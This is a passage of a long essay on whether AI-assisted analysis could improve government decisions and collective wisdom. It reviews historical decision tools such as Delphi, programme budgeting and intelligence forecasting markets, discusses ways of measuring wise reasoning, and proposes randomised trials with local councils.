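One substitute is to test for coherence. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a model answers a dilemma and then defends its answer against critical questions. Two other models score the defence, and people review the cases where the two disagree. This should expose answers that the model can't support with reasons, but it won't catch a mistake that both scoring models share. Nor will it count against someone who keeps the minister's first principle and accepts depletion, because that position is coherent.

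Expert panels are another option. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate the same 52 critiques, then spend seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They told the raters not to change a score just because others disagreed. The final ratings were close on nearly everything, including the strength of one critique whose conclusion some raters believed and others rejected. One of the three large disagreements that remained was about how compelling a thought experiment felt, which is also what Boonin and the minister disagree about.

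This is the best evidence that philosophers can judge arguments without first agreeing on the answers. However, the panel was small, and at least two of its members work on the risks of AI. Experts have biases too. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. A panel's opinions can also quickly become a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) already grades models by how closely they match the dataset's reference rater.

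Agreement is more impressive when people reach it from different starting points. If a Kantian, a utilitarian and a Confucian all came to accept the same objection, it would be harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Developers could look for similar agreement among models trained on different traditions. But it would mean little if the models shared most of their training. Leading models' errors are already strongly correlated in forecasting. Similarly, people who come to agree after consulting the same chatbot may have adopted the view it gave them.

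### What would count as a gain

A convincing improvement in reasoning would last when people no longer have the AI's help. To test this, researchers could recruit adults who disagree about what a country owes to future generations and randomly assign each of them to spend an hour with an AI critic, with a list of objections written by philosophers, or thinking alone. A month later, everyone would work on new cases without help.

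Participants would judge pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant details, which measures consistency. They would write the strongest objection to their own view, and people who hold that objection would say whether it was stated fairly. They would also look for planted flaws in arguments for both sides and say how sure they were about each one. This last task matters because someone can become consistent by applying a bad principle everywhere. It would also show if the AI critic had only made people more confident, because they would be surer of their answers without finding more flaws.

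The trial could be fairly small, since detecting an advantage of d = 0.3 with 80% probability would take about 175 people in each group. The researchers should also give the critic the same arguments while telling it that the user holds the opposite view, and check whether its objections change. If the critic's users did better than the people who thought alone but no better than those who read the list, a good pamphlet could replace the critic.

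## Have governments decided better when given better analysis?

Governments were trying to improve their decisions with new methods of analysis long before language models existed. Their experience is mainly evidence about the fourth link in the chain, whether people in power act on a good conclusion. The older methods took more time and labour than AI does, so they are an imperfect guide to how governments will use it. But several did well enough in tests to give officials good reason to use them, and officials often didn't.

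### Asking experts separately

In the early 1950s the RAND Corporation, which worked mostly for the US Air Force, asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who ran the exercise, kept the experts apart so that nobody could dominate the others. Over five rounds of questions, the experts learned which considerations the others had raised and could revise their estimates. The first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last ranged from 167 to 360.

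This became the Delphi method. Usually, the organiser tells everyone the group's median answer and the spread, asks people with extreme answers for their reasons, and repeats the process until the answers settle. The aim is to get a committee's knowledge without its social pressure. The Habermas Machine is similar in that it uses private opinions and a round of criticism.

People in a Delphi group may move towards the median simply because it is the median, so their answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Still, the evidence on accuracy is fairly favourable. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions,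 so it's unclear how far the results apply to experts advising a minister.

Delphi is still widely used. Medical bodies use it to write treatment guidelines, and Japan has based surveys of future technology on it since 1971. It needs only a questionnaire and an organiser. It also usually produces an agreed answer that a committee can publish, which would keep it popular even if it did not improve accuracy.

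### Budgeting by purpose

The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System was far more ambitious. An ordinary budget lists what each office spends on salaries, buildings and equipment. In the early 1960s, Robert McNamara's Pentagon began grouping spending by purpose instead, comparing ways to achieve each purpose, and projecting costs several years ahead. Air Force missiles and Navy missile submarines now appeared together as ways to deter a nuclear attack, so officials could ask which gave more for the money.

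In 1965 President Johnson ordered most civilian departments to adopt the system, promising Americans a better life at the lowest possible cost. Using it, the health department estimated that a seat belt campaign would cost $87 for each death it prevented, compared with about $43,000 for a programme against colon and rectal cancer. But the department couldn't move its cancer money to seat belts, because different committees in Congress, each with its own supporters, oversaw the two causes.

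Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse reviewed 16 agencies in 1969 and concluded that most of them planned and budgeted much as they had before. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. The political scientist Allen Schick blamed the failure partly on the separation of analysis from budgeting. Agencies wrote long programme documents for the analysts, then bargained over money in the old format, which Congress still used.

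The system survived in the Pentagon under a slightly different name. McNamara wanted the analysis, had authority over the armed services and used the results to choose between weapons. Its survival is only weak evidence of good decisions. A commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the system in 2024, largely because it was too slow to keep up with new technology. The Pentagon also fought the Vietnam War during the system's best years. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's analysis office, later wrote with Wayne Smith that the office had little influence on how the United States fought the war.

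### Meetings and maps on a computer

In the 1980s researchers at the University of Arizona and elsewhere built "group support systems", which gave everyone at a meeting a computer. Members typed their ideas anonymously and at the same time, and the software pooled the ideas for sorting and voting. In a one-hour meeting of 12 people, each person can speak for an average of five minutes, but everyone can type for the whole hour. IBM and Boeing reported that such meetings cut labour by half or more.

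Controlled experiments gave less favourable results. Izak Benbasat and Lai-Huat Lim pooled the early ones in 1993 and found that the systems improved decisions, produced more ideas and made participation more equal. But groups using them took longer, agreed less and were less satisfied. Jerry Fjermestad and Starr Roxanne Hiltz later reviewed about 200 experiments and most often found no difference from face-to-face meetings. The software did better in only 16.6% of the comparisons. In 2002 Boris Baltes and colleagues pooled studies of groups that communicated by computer, including by plain typed chat, and found them slower and less effective than groups meeting face to face.

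Most of the meeting rooms fell out of use. Robert Briggs and colleagues observed in 2003 that organisations tended to abandon them when the trained facilitator moved to another job. The researchers proposed building the software into tasks that teams often repeat, so that members could run the meetings themselves.

Rittel, who described wicked problems, also helped design a tool for them. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz proposed the Issue-Based Information System for political decisions. It records a discussion as questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. Unlike an argument map, which starts from a conclusion, it lets anyone challenge an earlier question by adding a new one, such as "Do we need a road?" in response to "Where should the road go?"

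Jeff Conklin turned the idea into software in the late 1980s. A team at the computer company NCR found 11 errors while converting its design notes into the new format, and estimated that catching them early saved three to six times what the note-taking had cost. A group at the power company Southern California Edison used the software for about ten years. Both are case reports by people who promoted the method, and neither had a comparison group. Issue mapping never became a normal part of government, perhaps because somebody has to classify each remark in a meeting as people talk, which takes a lot of skill.

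### A forecasting tournament and a classified market

The American intelligence agencies' forecasting projects are the closest precedent for AI forecasting tools. In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. IARPA also paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events from 2011 to 2015. The competition produced over a million forecasts on 500 events, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019).

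The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, tested its methods by randomly assigning forecasters to them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, which are halved here to match the more familiar scale from 0 to 1. In the first year, untrained people working alone scored about 0.20 in the middle two weeks of a question, while people who worked in teams and had taken a 45-minute course in probability scored about 0.15. In the second year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters in small teams, and they scored about 0.10. The project had chosen these superforecasters for their skill, so teamwork explains only part of their lead.

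It is less certain that the projects beat the agencies' own analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) accepts that some teams of forecasters do better than large crowds and simple statistical rules, but treats the claim that they beat analysts with classified information as separate. The main evidence for that claim is Stastny and Lehner's study, in which the classified market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcome than the probabilities readers took from intelligence reports. But the readers' own guesses, made before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market.

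Some of the reports' disadvantage may have come from their wording. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of probability, including those that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Whatever the exact size of the advantage, the agencies hardly used it. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. None of the 25 national security professionals interviewed for the paper knew of any report that used forecasts from the tournament. The National Intelligence Council took charge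 of the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, which didn't consider running a finished system part of its job. The funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues asked the 25 interviewees how to make such projects last, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. Analysts gained nothing professionally from citing the market, and one interviewee thought that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. In 56% of the interviews, an obstacle was that decision-makers weren't interested. One official argued that most big choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is sometimes true, as with the town that should evacuate at either 40% or 60%, but a government can't know until it has worked out its own threshold. In 48% of the interviews, an obstacle was that people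 didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.

Many of the interviewees thought a senior "champion" could solve the problem by asking to see the forecasts. Others wanted a rule, and 60% supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality, which is roughly what civilian departments did with Johnson's budgeting system.

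IARPA launched its next attempt, the CREATE programme, to help decision-makers as well as analysts (IARPA, 2017), but it also closed early. Turan, Hickman and Barrett were still urging the intelligence agencies to adopt crowd forecasting in *Collaborative Intelligence* (December 2024).

### Telling Brazilian mayors about research

These histories can't show what would have happened without the tools. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a comparison group. At a conference for newly elected Brazilian mayors in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described trials in which the letters had raised payments and gave the mayors a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had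 been invited phoned the town halls to ask whether they sent reminders.

About 32% of the towns in the comparison group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the adoption rate by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitations led about four in every 100 invited towns to adopt the policy (0.38 × 10.3 ≈ 3.9).

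That is an encouraging result for one short talk. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to attend as the others, and Hjort and colleagues found no clear sign that they were less likely to act on what they heard. This is some evidence against the view that politicians respond only to votes. In a related experiment with 764 officials, participants gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Their estimates then moved towards the study's findings, with no sign of confirmation bias, though about a quarter of them didn't change their minds at all.

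Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so they were easy to adopt. The mayors might also have adopted them after a recommendation with no research behind it.

### American cities that ran their own trials

A government might give even more weight to evidence it has produced itself. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. Most of the trials tested the wording of a letter or email, such as one asking people to pay a fine. On average, the new wording raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%. The cities had helped to design the messages and had already approved them, so adopting a successful one should have been easy.

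The cities adopted 20 of the 73, or 27%. The strength of the results made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions with a clear positive effect and 25% of those that had appeared to backfire. They adopted 38% of the versions with effects in the top third and 17% of those in the bottom third, but chance could explain the gap.

What mattered was whether the city had been sending a message of that kind before the trial.

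| | Trials | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The trial changed an existing message | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| The trial created a new message | 52 | 6 (12%) |

If a city already sends a letter every month, somebody only has to change the text, whereas a new letter needs a person, a budget and a place in the calendar. Whenever cities failed to adopt a new message, they had stopped sending anything rather than gone back to different wording. The gap in adoption between existing and new communications was 55 points, though researchers and staff at similar units had expected 11. It was about as large for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it also appeared within single cities.

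Nobody assigned trials to existing or new messages at random, so some hidden difference between the two could explain part of this association. If it is causal, changing an existing message raises adoption much more than better evidence does. Cities would have adopted about 49 of the 73 trials' messages if all the trials had changed existing messages (the 67% rate), but only about 22 if all had produced clear positive results (the 30% rate). DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city staff what would most help them adopt successful messages. Staff ranked priority from their leaders first and stronger evidence near the bottom.

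Other organisations have similar records. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 development projects with American funding, of which 24% grew to reach more than a million people. Projects that used an established distribution network did better. Chinese ministries had a higher rate, extending 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. Private firms don't obviously do better than governments. In one study of football makers in Pakistan, only 14% adopted a more efficient way of cutting the material.

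### Reports that nobody needs to read

Martha Feldman and James March offered an explanation for why organisations keep commissioning analysis they make little use of in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They observed that organisations often collect information with little bearing on the decision, gather some of it after they have decided, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. They argued that organisations do this partly because people see gathering information as a sign of competence. An official who consults widely looks responsible, even if the consultation changes nothing.

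Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy has a 20% chance of failing. If it fails, the minister will suffer 40 units of blame without a supporting report and only 10 with one. The report reduces the minister's expected blame by 6 units (0.2 × (40 − 10)), so it is worth commissioning if its drawbacks for the minister amount to less than 6 units, even if the minister never reads it.

AI makes reports much faster to produce, so if this theory is right, there will be many more of them but not much more reading. The reports might also stop protecting anyone, since a document that took two minutes to produce is poor evidence of care. Ministers would then need another way to show that they had thought about a decision, and answering hard questions about the analysis would be a good one.

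### Routine and rare decisions

Analysis seems to have changed decisions most where officials made the same choice repeatedly and could soon measure the result. The tax reminders and the existing city letters are the clearest cases. The civilian budgeting system covered annual decisions, but departments and their supporters disagreed about what the money was for, and no estimate of cost per death could settle that. Anyone could check the intelligence forecasts afterwards, but each concerned an unusual situation, and no regular step in the work required them.

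| | Results soon measurable | Goals in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Tax reminders, city letters | Dividing a health budget |
| Rare | Forecasts of a coup or a missile test | Going to war, limiting powerful AI |

These cases are few, and people remember most of them because they were unusually successful or disappointing. If the pattern is real, it's bad news for the larger hopes about AI tools, which mostly concern decisions in the bottom right corner, such as whether to allow AI agents more capable than people. A government will make that decision only a few times and may not learn for years whether it chose well, and the people involved want different things.

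Rare decisions do have the advantage that leaders pay attention to them. City staff said that priority from the top was what they lacked most, while a president facing a crisis already knows that it matters. One of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought it usually takes a disaster like the September 11 attacks to make agencies look for new sources of advice. Tools already used in a routine process, such as a weekly briefing, would be ready when that happened.

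### Whether AI is different

Supporters of AI tools can fairly object that the older ones were slow, expensive and hard to use. A Delphi study could take weeks, a group support system needed a special room and a trained facilitator, and issue mapping needed an expert note-taker. A language model could do much of that work in minutes. The objection is strong for these tools, so their decline is weak evidence of what AI could achieve.

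It is weaker for forecasting. Difficulty of use came up as an obstacle in only 8% of the interviews about the classified market. That figure may be too low, because everyone interviewed already knew the forecasting projects, and people who found the tools too much trouble may never have learned about them. AI could also resolve another complaint, that officials received a number without the reasoning behind it. But easier tools wouldn't have given analysts a reason to cite the market or made an office willing to run it. Cost wasn't the main obstacle for the cities' emails either.

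Evidence from governments that use AI is thin and mostly about time saved. Nobody has shown that Britain's Consult tool leads ministers to better decisions. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In its own trial, the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. People with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than people without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. Newer models would probably do better with spreadsheets.

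A fairer test would separate the effect of making analysis cheaper from the effect of building it into a department's routine. Researchers could offer an AI policy tool to many city departments and, in a random half of them, also add its output to an existing form or meeting. If the tool changed decisions equally in both halves, the obstacle was cost. If it worked only in the second half, AI would have much the same problem as the letters that cities stopped sending.

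AI may also bypass the bureaucracy, because leaders can consult it themselves. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. That August Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used such tools for a second opinion. Unlike the classified market, this didn't require any agency to adopt anything. But when a leader consults a chatbot privately, colleagues who might notice a bad answer don't see it, and outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot improved the decision unless somebody publishes the records.

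## How could anyone tell that a society has become wiser?

Researchers can score how a group reasons, how accurate its forecasts are, how its members think and how its decisions turn out, but any of these scores can rise without the society becoming wiser. Published records would let outsiders see what a leader asked a chatbot and what the leader then did, though someone would still have to judge whether the decision was any wiser.

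### Do people's choices fit their reasons?

The Deliberative Reason Index measures whether a group's disagreements make sense, on the principle that the more two people share the relevant beliefs and values, the more similar their policy preferences should be. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to 19 forums, including a citizens' jury on the future of a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. The jurors rated their agreement with statements on questions such as whether the track's erosion was damaging coral reefs, and ranked five options ranging from closing the track to surfacing it.

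Researchers then take every pair of people and calculate two correlations, one between their answers to the statements and one between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means they are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the version that Flechtner (2026) gives in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

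Here is an invented example with three people whose rankings stay the same throughout.

| Pair | Rankings | Statements before | Gap | Statements after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A and C | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so the index rises from −0.2 to 0.8. C now agrees with the others less than before, but the index still rises because it measures understanding rather than consensus, and C's different choice of policy fits C's different view of the issue. However, it would rise just as much if C had only picked up reasons to defend a ranking C already liked. It also doesn't measure whether beliefs are true, so a group that shares a false belief about the track could score a perfect 1.

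The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In the Queensland jury, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, people who only filled in the surveys didn't improve, so the discussion probably caused at least some of the gain. A later analysis of 22 forums found a statistically clear rise in 14 and a clear fall in one.

The index can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in scores for good discussion. Flechtner describes 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents, using models from late 2025. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 for justifying their views and respecting each other, close to the 2.98 for people. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people.

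The index would be hard to use for tracking a whole society, because each issue needs its own survey. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, explains that researchers usually draw the survey statements from long interviews and media coverage, with no standard procedure, which makes scores hard to compare. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) also offers two versions of the formula. If a country scored 0.3 on road policy in 2030 and 0.5 on gene editing in 2040, the higher score would be very weak evidence that the country had improved.

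### Rating the reasoning

Another approach is to have people grade the reasoning behind decisions. In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, 15 people who had, or were studying for, a research degree in the humanities each scored the same 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. They had two hours of training and used eight of the official American standards for intelligence analysis.

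A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.37, where 1 would mean that raters agreed perfectly. The average of three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.61, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters should have a reliability of about

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, reaching 0.8 would take about seven raters. That is affordable for a trial but expensive for every decision a government makes.

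Averaging the raters' scores removes their individual quirks but not the mistakes they share. Some of the Melbourne raters complained that the standards rewarded box-ticking, and one described a report that scored very well without answering the question. That report was unwise by Cotton-Barratt's definition, because its writer had lost track of its purpose.

### Calibration

Governments could also track the accuracy of their own forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) measures calibration by grouping similar forecasts, finding the gap between the average forecast and the actual rate in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighting each by group size. Suppose a finance ministry gives 60 events a 20% chance and 18 of them happen (30%), and gives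 40 events a 70% chance and 24 happen (60%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

If that figure fell to 0.03 over a decade, the ministry might have become better at judging how much it knows, or it might have started asking easier questions. It could also be almost perfectly calibrated but useless if it forecast the historical rate of recessions every year. Asking the same kinds of questions each year, and reporting the Brier score as well, would make it harder to get a low figure in either of these ways.

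Successful warnings are more awkward to score. If officials give a cholera outbreak a 60% chance and the health ministry responds by preventing it, the officials' forecasting record looks worse even though their forecast was good.

### Measuring wisdom in individuals

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom directly. In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung, Grossmann and colleagues tested a questionnaire called the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale on 4,463 people. Respondents recall a real conflict and say how much they did things such as take the other person's perspective, consider that they might be wrong, and look for a compromise. People flattered themselves less when asked about one event than when asked how wise they generally are.

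People's wise-reasoning scores varied considerably between situations. According to *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, scores taken two years apart correlated at 0.48, and the scale's correlations with other wisdom measures were only 0.19 to 0.39. Researchers have still used the scale to compare whole populations. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, for example, asked people about conflicts with a friend or colleague, but a region whose people handle such conflicts well could still be badly governed.

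The scale also assumes some answers about what is wise. An abolitionist who refused any compromise with slaveholders would lose points for it.

Swartwood, in *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?*, argues that this problem affects wisdom tests in general. Researchers know that choosing the best move is a better sign of chess skill than a good memory, because they can check both against who wins. Swartwood imagines Mess, a game with the same board and pieces but no clear way to tell who has won, so nobody could say which abilities made someone good at it. Similarly, researchers would need to know which decisions were wise to validate a test of wisdom.

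### Outcomes and luck

Having fewer disasters wouldn't show that a society had become wiser, because it could just have been lucky. Similarly, Musschenga and Meynen (2017) point out that an architect who makes random changes to a design hasn't made progress if the house happens to come out better.

Suppose better judgment halves the yearly chance of a great disaster from 2% to 1%. A society that has improved then has a 74% chance of avoiding one for 30 years (0.99³⁰), compared with 55% for a society that hasn't (0.98³⁰). Someone who starts out 50% sure that a society has improved should be only about 58% sure after 30 years without a disaster, and even less sure if the disaster was rarer to begin with.

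Reversals are more common but harder to interpret. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, which could be evidence that the country made a foolish decision or that it was able to correct one. Having few reversals isn't clear evidence of wisdom either, since a government that never admits a mistake will also have very few.

Regret has a similar flaw. People who regret a decision judge it with knowledge that the decision-makers didn't have, and sometimes with different values. A regime that controlled schools and the press for long enough could make a terrible decision that nobody alive regretted.

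### The circularity problem

Values are a deeper problem than luck. Suppose that after ten years of AI-assisted debate, a country accepts a lower standard of living so that many more people can exist in the future, with lives just worth living. Totalists, who add up everyone's welfare, may call this moral progress. People who hold a critical-level view, on which a new life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive threshold, may call it a disaster. An evaluator has to choose between these theories to score the change, but the debate was partly meant to find out which theory is right.

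People often think their moral views are more advanced than their ancestors', but to justify this they seem to need a fixed standard to measure both against (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). Abandoning the idea of progress isn't easy either, because people seem to need it to say which social changes they should protect and which they should resist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In *Moral progress*, Lumer offers criteria that he says he can justify without circularity, including one based on social well-being. They may be good criteria, but someone who thinks rights matter more than well-being would reject a score based on them.

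*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) considers whether good methods of moral inquiry could count as progress in themselves, which would make it much easier to tell whether a society had become wiser. But if a fair and careful debate ended with a vote to bring back slavery, most people would conclude that something had gone wrong with the debate, so they judge methods partly by their results.

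### Partial escapes

Consistency is the easiest property to check without a complete moral theory. A test could show that a government spends ten times as much to save a life on the roads as to save one from air pollution, and can't explain why. But a slave-owning society could still pass by leaving enslaved people out of every calculation.

Openness to correction seems more promising, because an evaluator doesn't need to know all the right answers to see how a society handles mistakes. Useful signs include whether critics can speak safely and how long a policy lasts after strong evidence against it appears. But a society that gives in to every objection is gullible, so the test has to include bad objections as well. Suppose one council changes its mind after 70% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones, while another does so after 80% and 60%. The first council is better at telling good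 objections from bad, even though it is less willing to change. Researchers could run this test with factual objections, since they can check which of those are sound.

Endorsement by people who started with opposed views is also good evidence, as it is for Community Notes, but only if their disagreements are relevant to the question. In 1850, for example, free traders and protectionists could have agreed that women shouldn't vote. Future people and animals also can't take part in the endorsement.

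Researchers can test a measure of collective wisdom against past moral changes. A good measure should count the abolition of slavery as progress and the spread of forced sterilisation in the early twentieth century as decline. But evaluators choose these cases using present-day values, so a measure that only tracked agreement with those values would also pass. Language models pose a further problem because their training data include present-day judgements of these changes. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before a change and see which side its answers supported, though it would learn the prejudices of the time along with the arguments against them.

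All four tests expose failure better than they prove success. If a society contradicts itself, silences its critics and pleases only one faction, it probably isn't becoming wiser, whichever moral theory is true. But a society that passes all four could still be wrong about something nobody has thought to question.

### Why countries are too few

Even a perfect measure would need enough societies to compare. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, the number needed in each group is about

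*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

When *d* is 0.3, this gives 15.68 / 0.09, or about 175 in each arm of the trial. Researchers could recruit 350 discussion groups, and the Brazilian experiment on tax reminders involved 1,818 mayors, but the United Nations has only 193 member states. A trial that randomly split all of them into two groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Countries also copy one another, which would blur the difference between the groups. A single country that adopts AI tools and then seems to improve provides only one before-and-after comparison, and other things are changing at the same time.

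Unreliable scores increase the number of cases a trial needs. If the tools improve the true quality of reasoning by 0.3 standard deviations, and each case is scored by one rater as unreliable as those in Melbourne, the trial needs about 475 cases in each group. With three such raters per case, it needs about 285 in each group.

Scoring several decisions by each council provides more evidence than scoring only one. If the quality of any two decisions by the same council has a correlation of 0.2, ten of its decisions provide as much information as about 3.6 independent ones. Ten decisions from each of 50 councils would then provide as much information as about 179 independent decisions.

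### A trial with local councils

The most informative trial that seems feasible would use local councils, since they make many similar decisions. Researchers could recruit 400 councils that want AI tools and randomly choose half to get them immediately. The others would wait three years and meanwhile get equal funding for ordinary analysis, so that the trial wouldn't just measure the effect of extra resources.

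Before each major decision, every council would record its reasons and its forecasts of costs and effects. At least three raters would score the reasons without knowing which councils had the tools. Councillors and a random sample of residents would fill in the surveys for the Deliberative Reason Index. Over the following years, researchers would compare the forecasts with what happened, ask why councils had reversed any decisions, and ask residents from both sides of each dispute whether they regretted the result. After two years, researchers would also remove the tools from some randomly chosen councils to see how well the councillors reasoned without them.

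If the forecasts and reasons improved but the decisions stayed much the same, the sceptics who blame incentives would have a good case. If decisions improved but councils that lost the tools did worse than councils that had never had them, that would support the worry that the tools weaken people's skills. Lasting improvement on most of the measures would favour the optimists, at least for local government. The result might not apply to a government deciding whether to go to war, which faces far more secrecy and rivalry than a council deciding where to build a school.

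Neighbouring councils might share the tools' advice, which would make the two groups look more alike. Assigning whole regions to one group or the other would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need more councils.

### Tests on past decisions

A council trial would take years, while tests on past decisions could give results almost immediately. Researchers would give an AI tool only the information available before a decision, ask for its advice and forecasts, and compare them with what happened. The main danger is that the tool might also have information about the outcome.

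Wang and colleagues built a system to keep later information out of forecasting tests. Models forecast as if it were July 1, 2026, using about 20 million news pages saved before that date. They can also search the live web, but another model first checks each page for information from after that date, without seeing the question or its answer. It withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it checked. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found only 14 that had passed the check but contained later information.

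No filter can remove what a model learned in training, so any decision used to test its advice must come after its training data ends. This rules out the most famous cases. If a current model were asked to advise the German government in July 1914, its training data would cover how the war went, and the people grading its advice would know too. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened if the government had taken different advice.

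Old decisions could be more useful for testing the measures themselves. Raters could score the reasoning in the minutes of 200 council decisions from ten years ago, without knowing the results, and researchers could then compare the scores with later costs, reversals and regrets. A sample of 200 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Richer councils might write better minutes and also get better results, so the researchers would need to compare councils with similar budgets. If the scores didn't predict results, higher scores from using an AI tool would be little evidence of greater wisdom.
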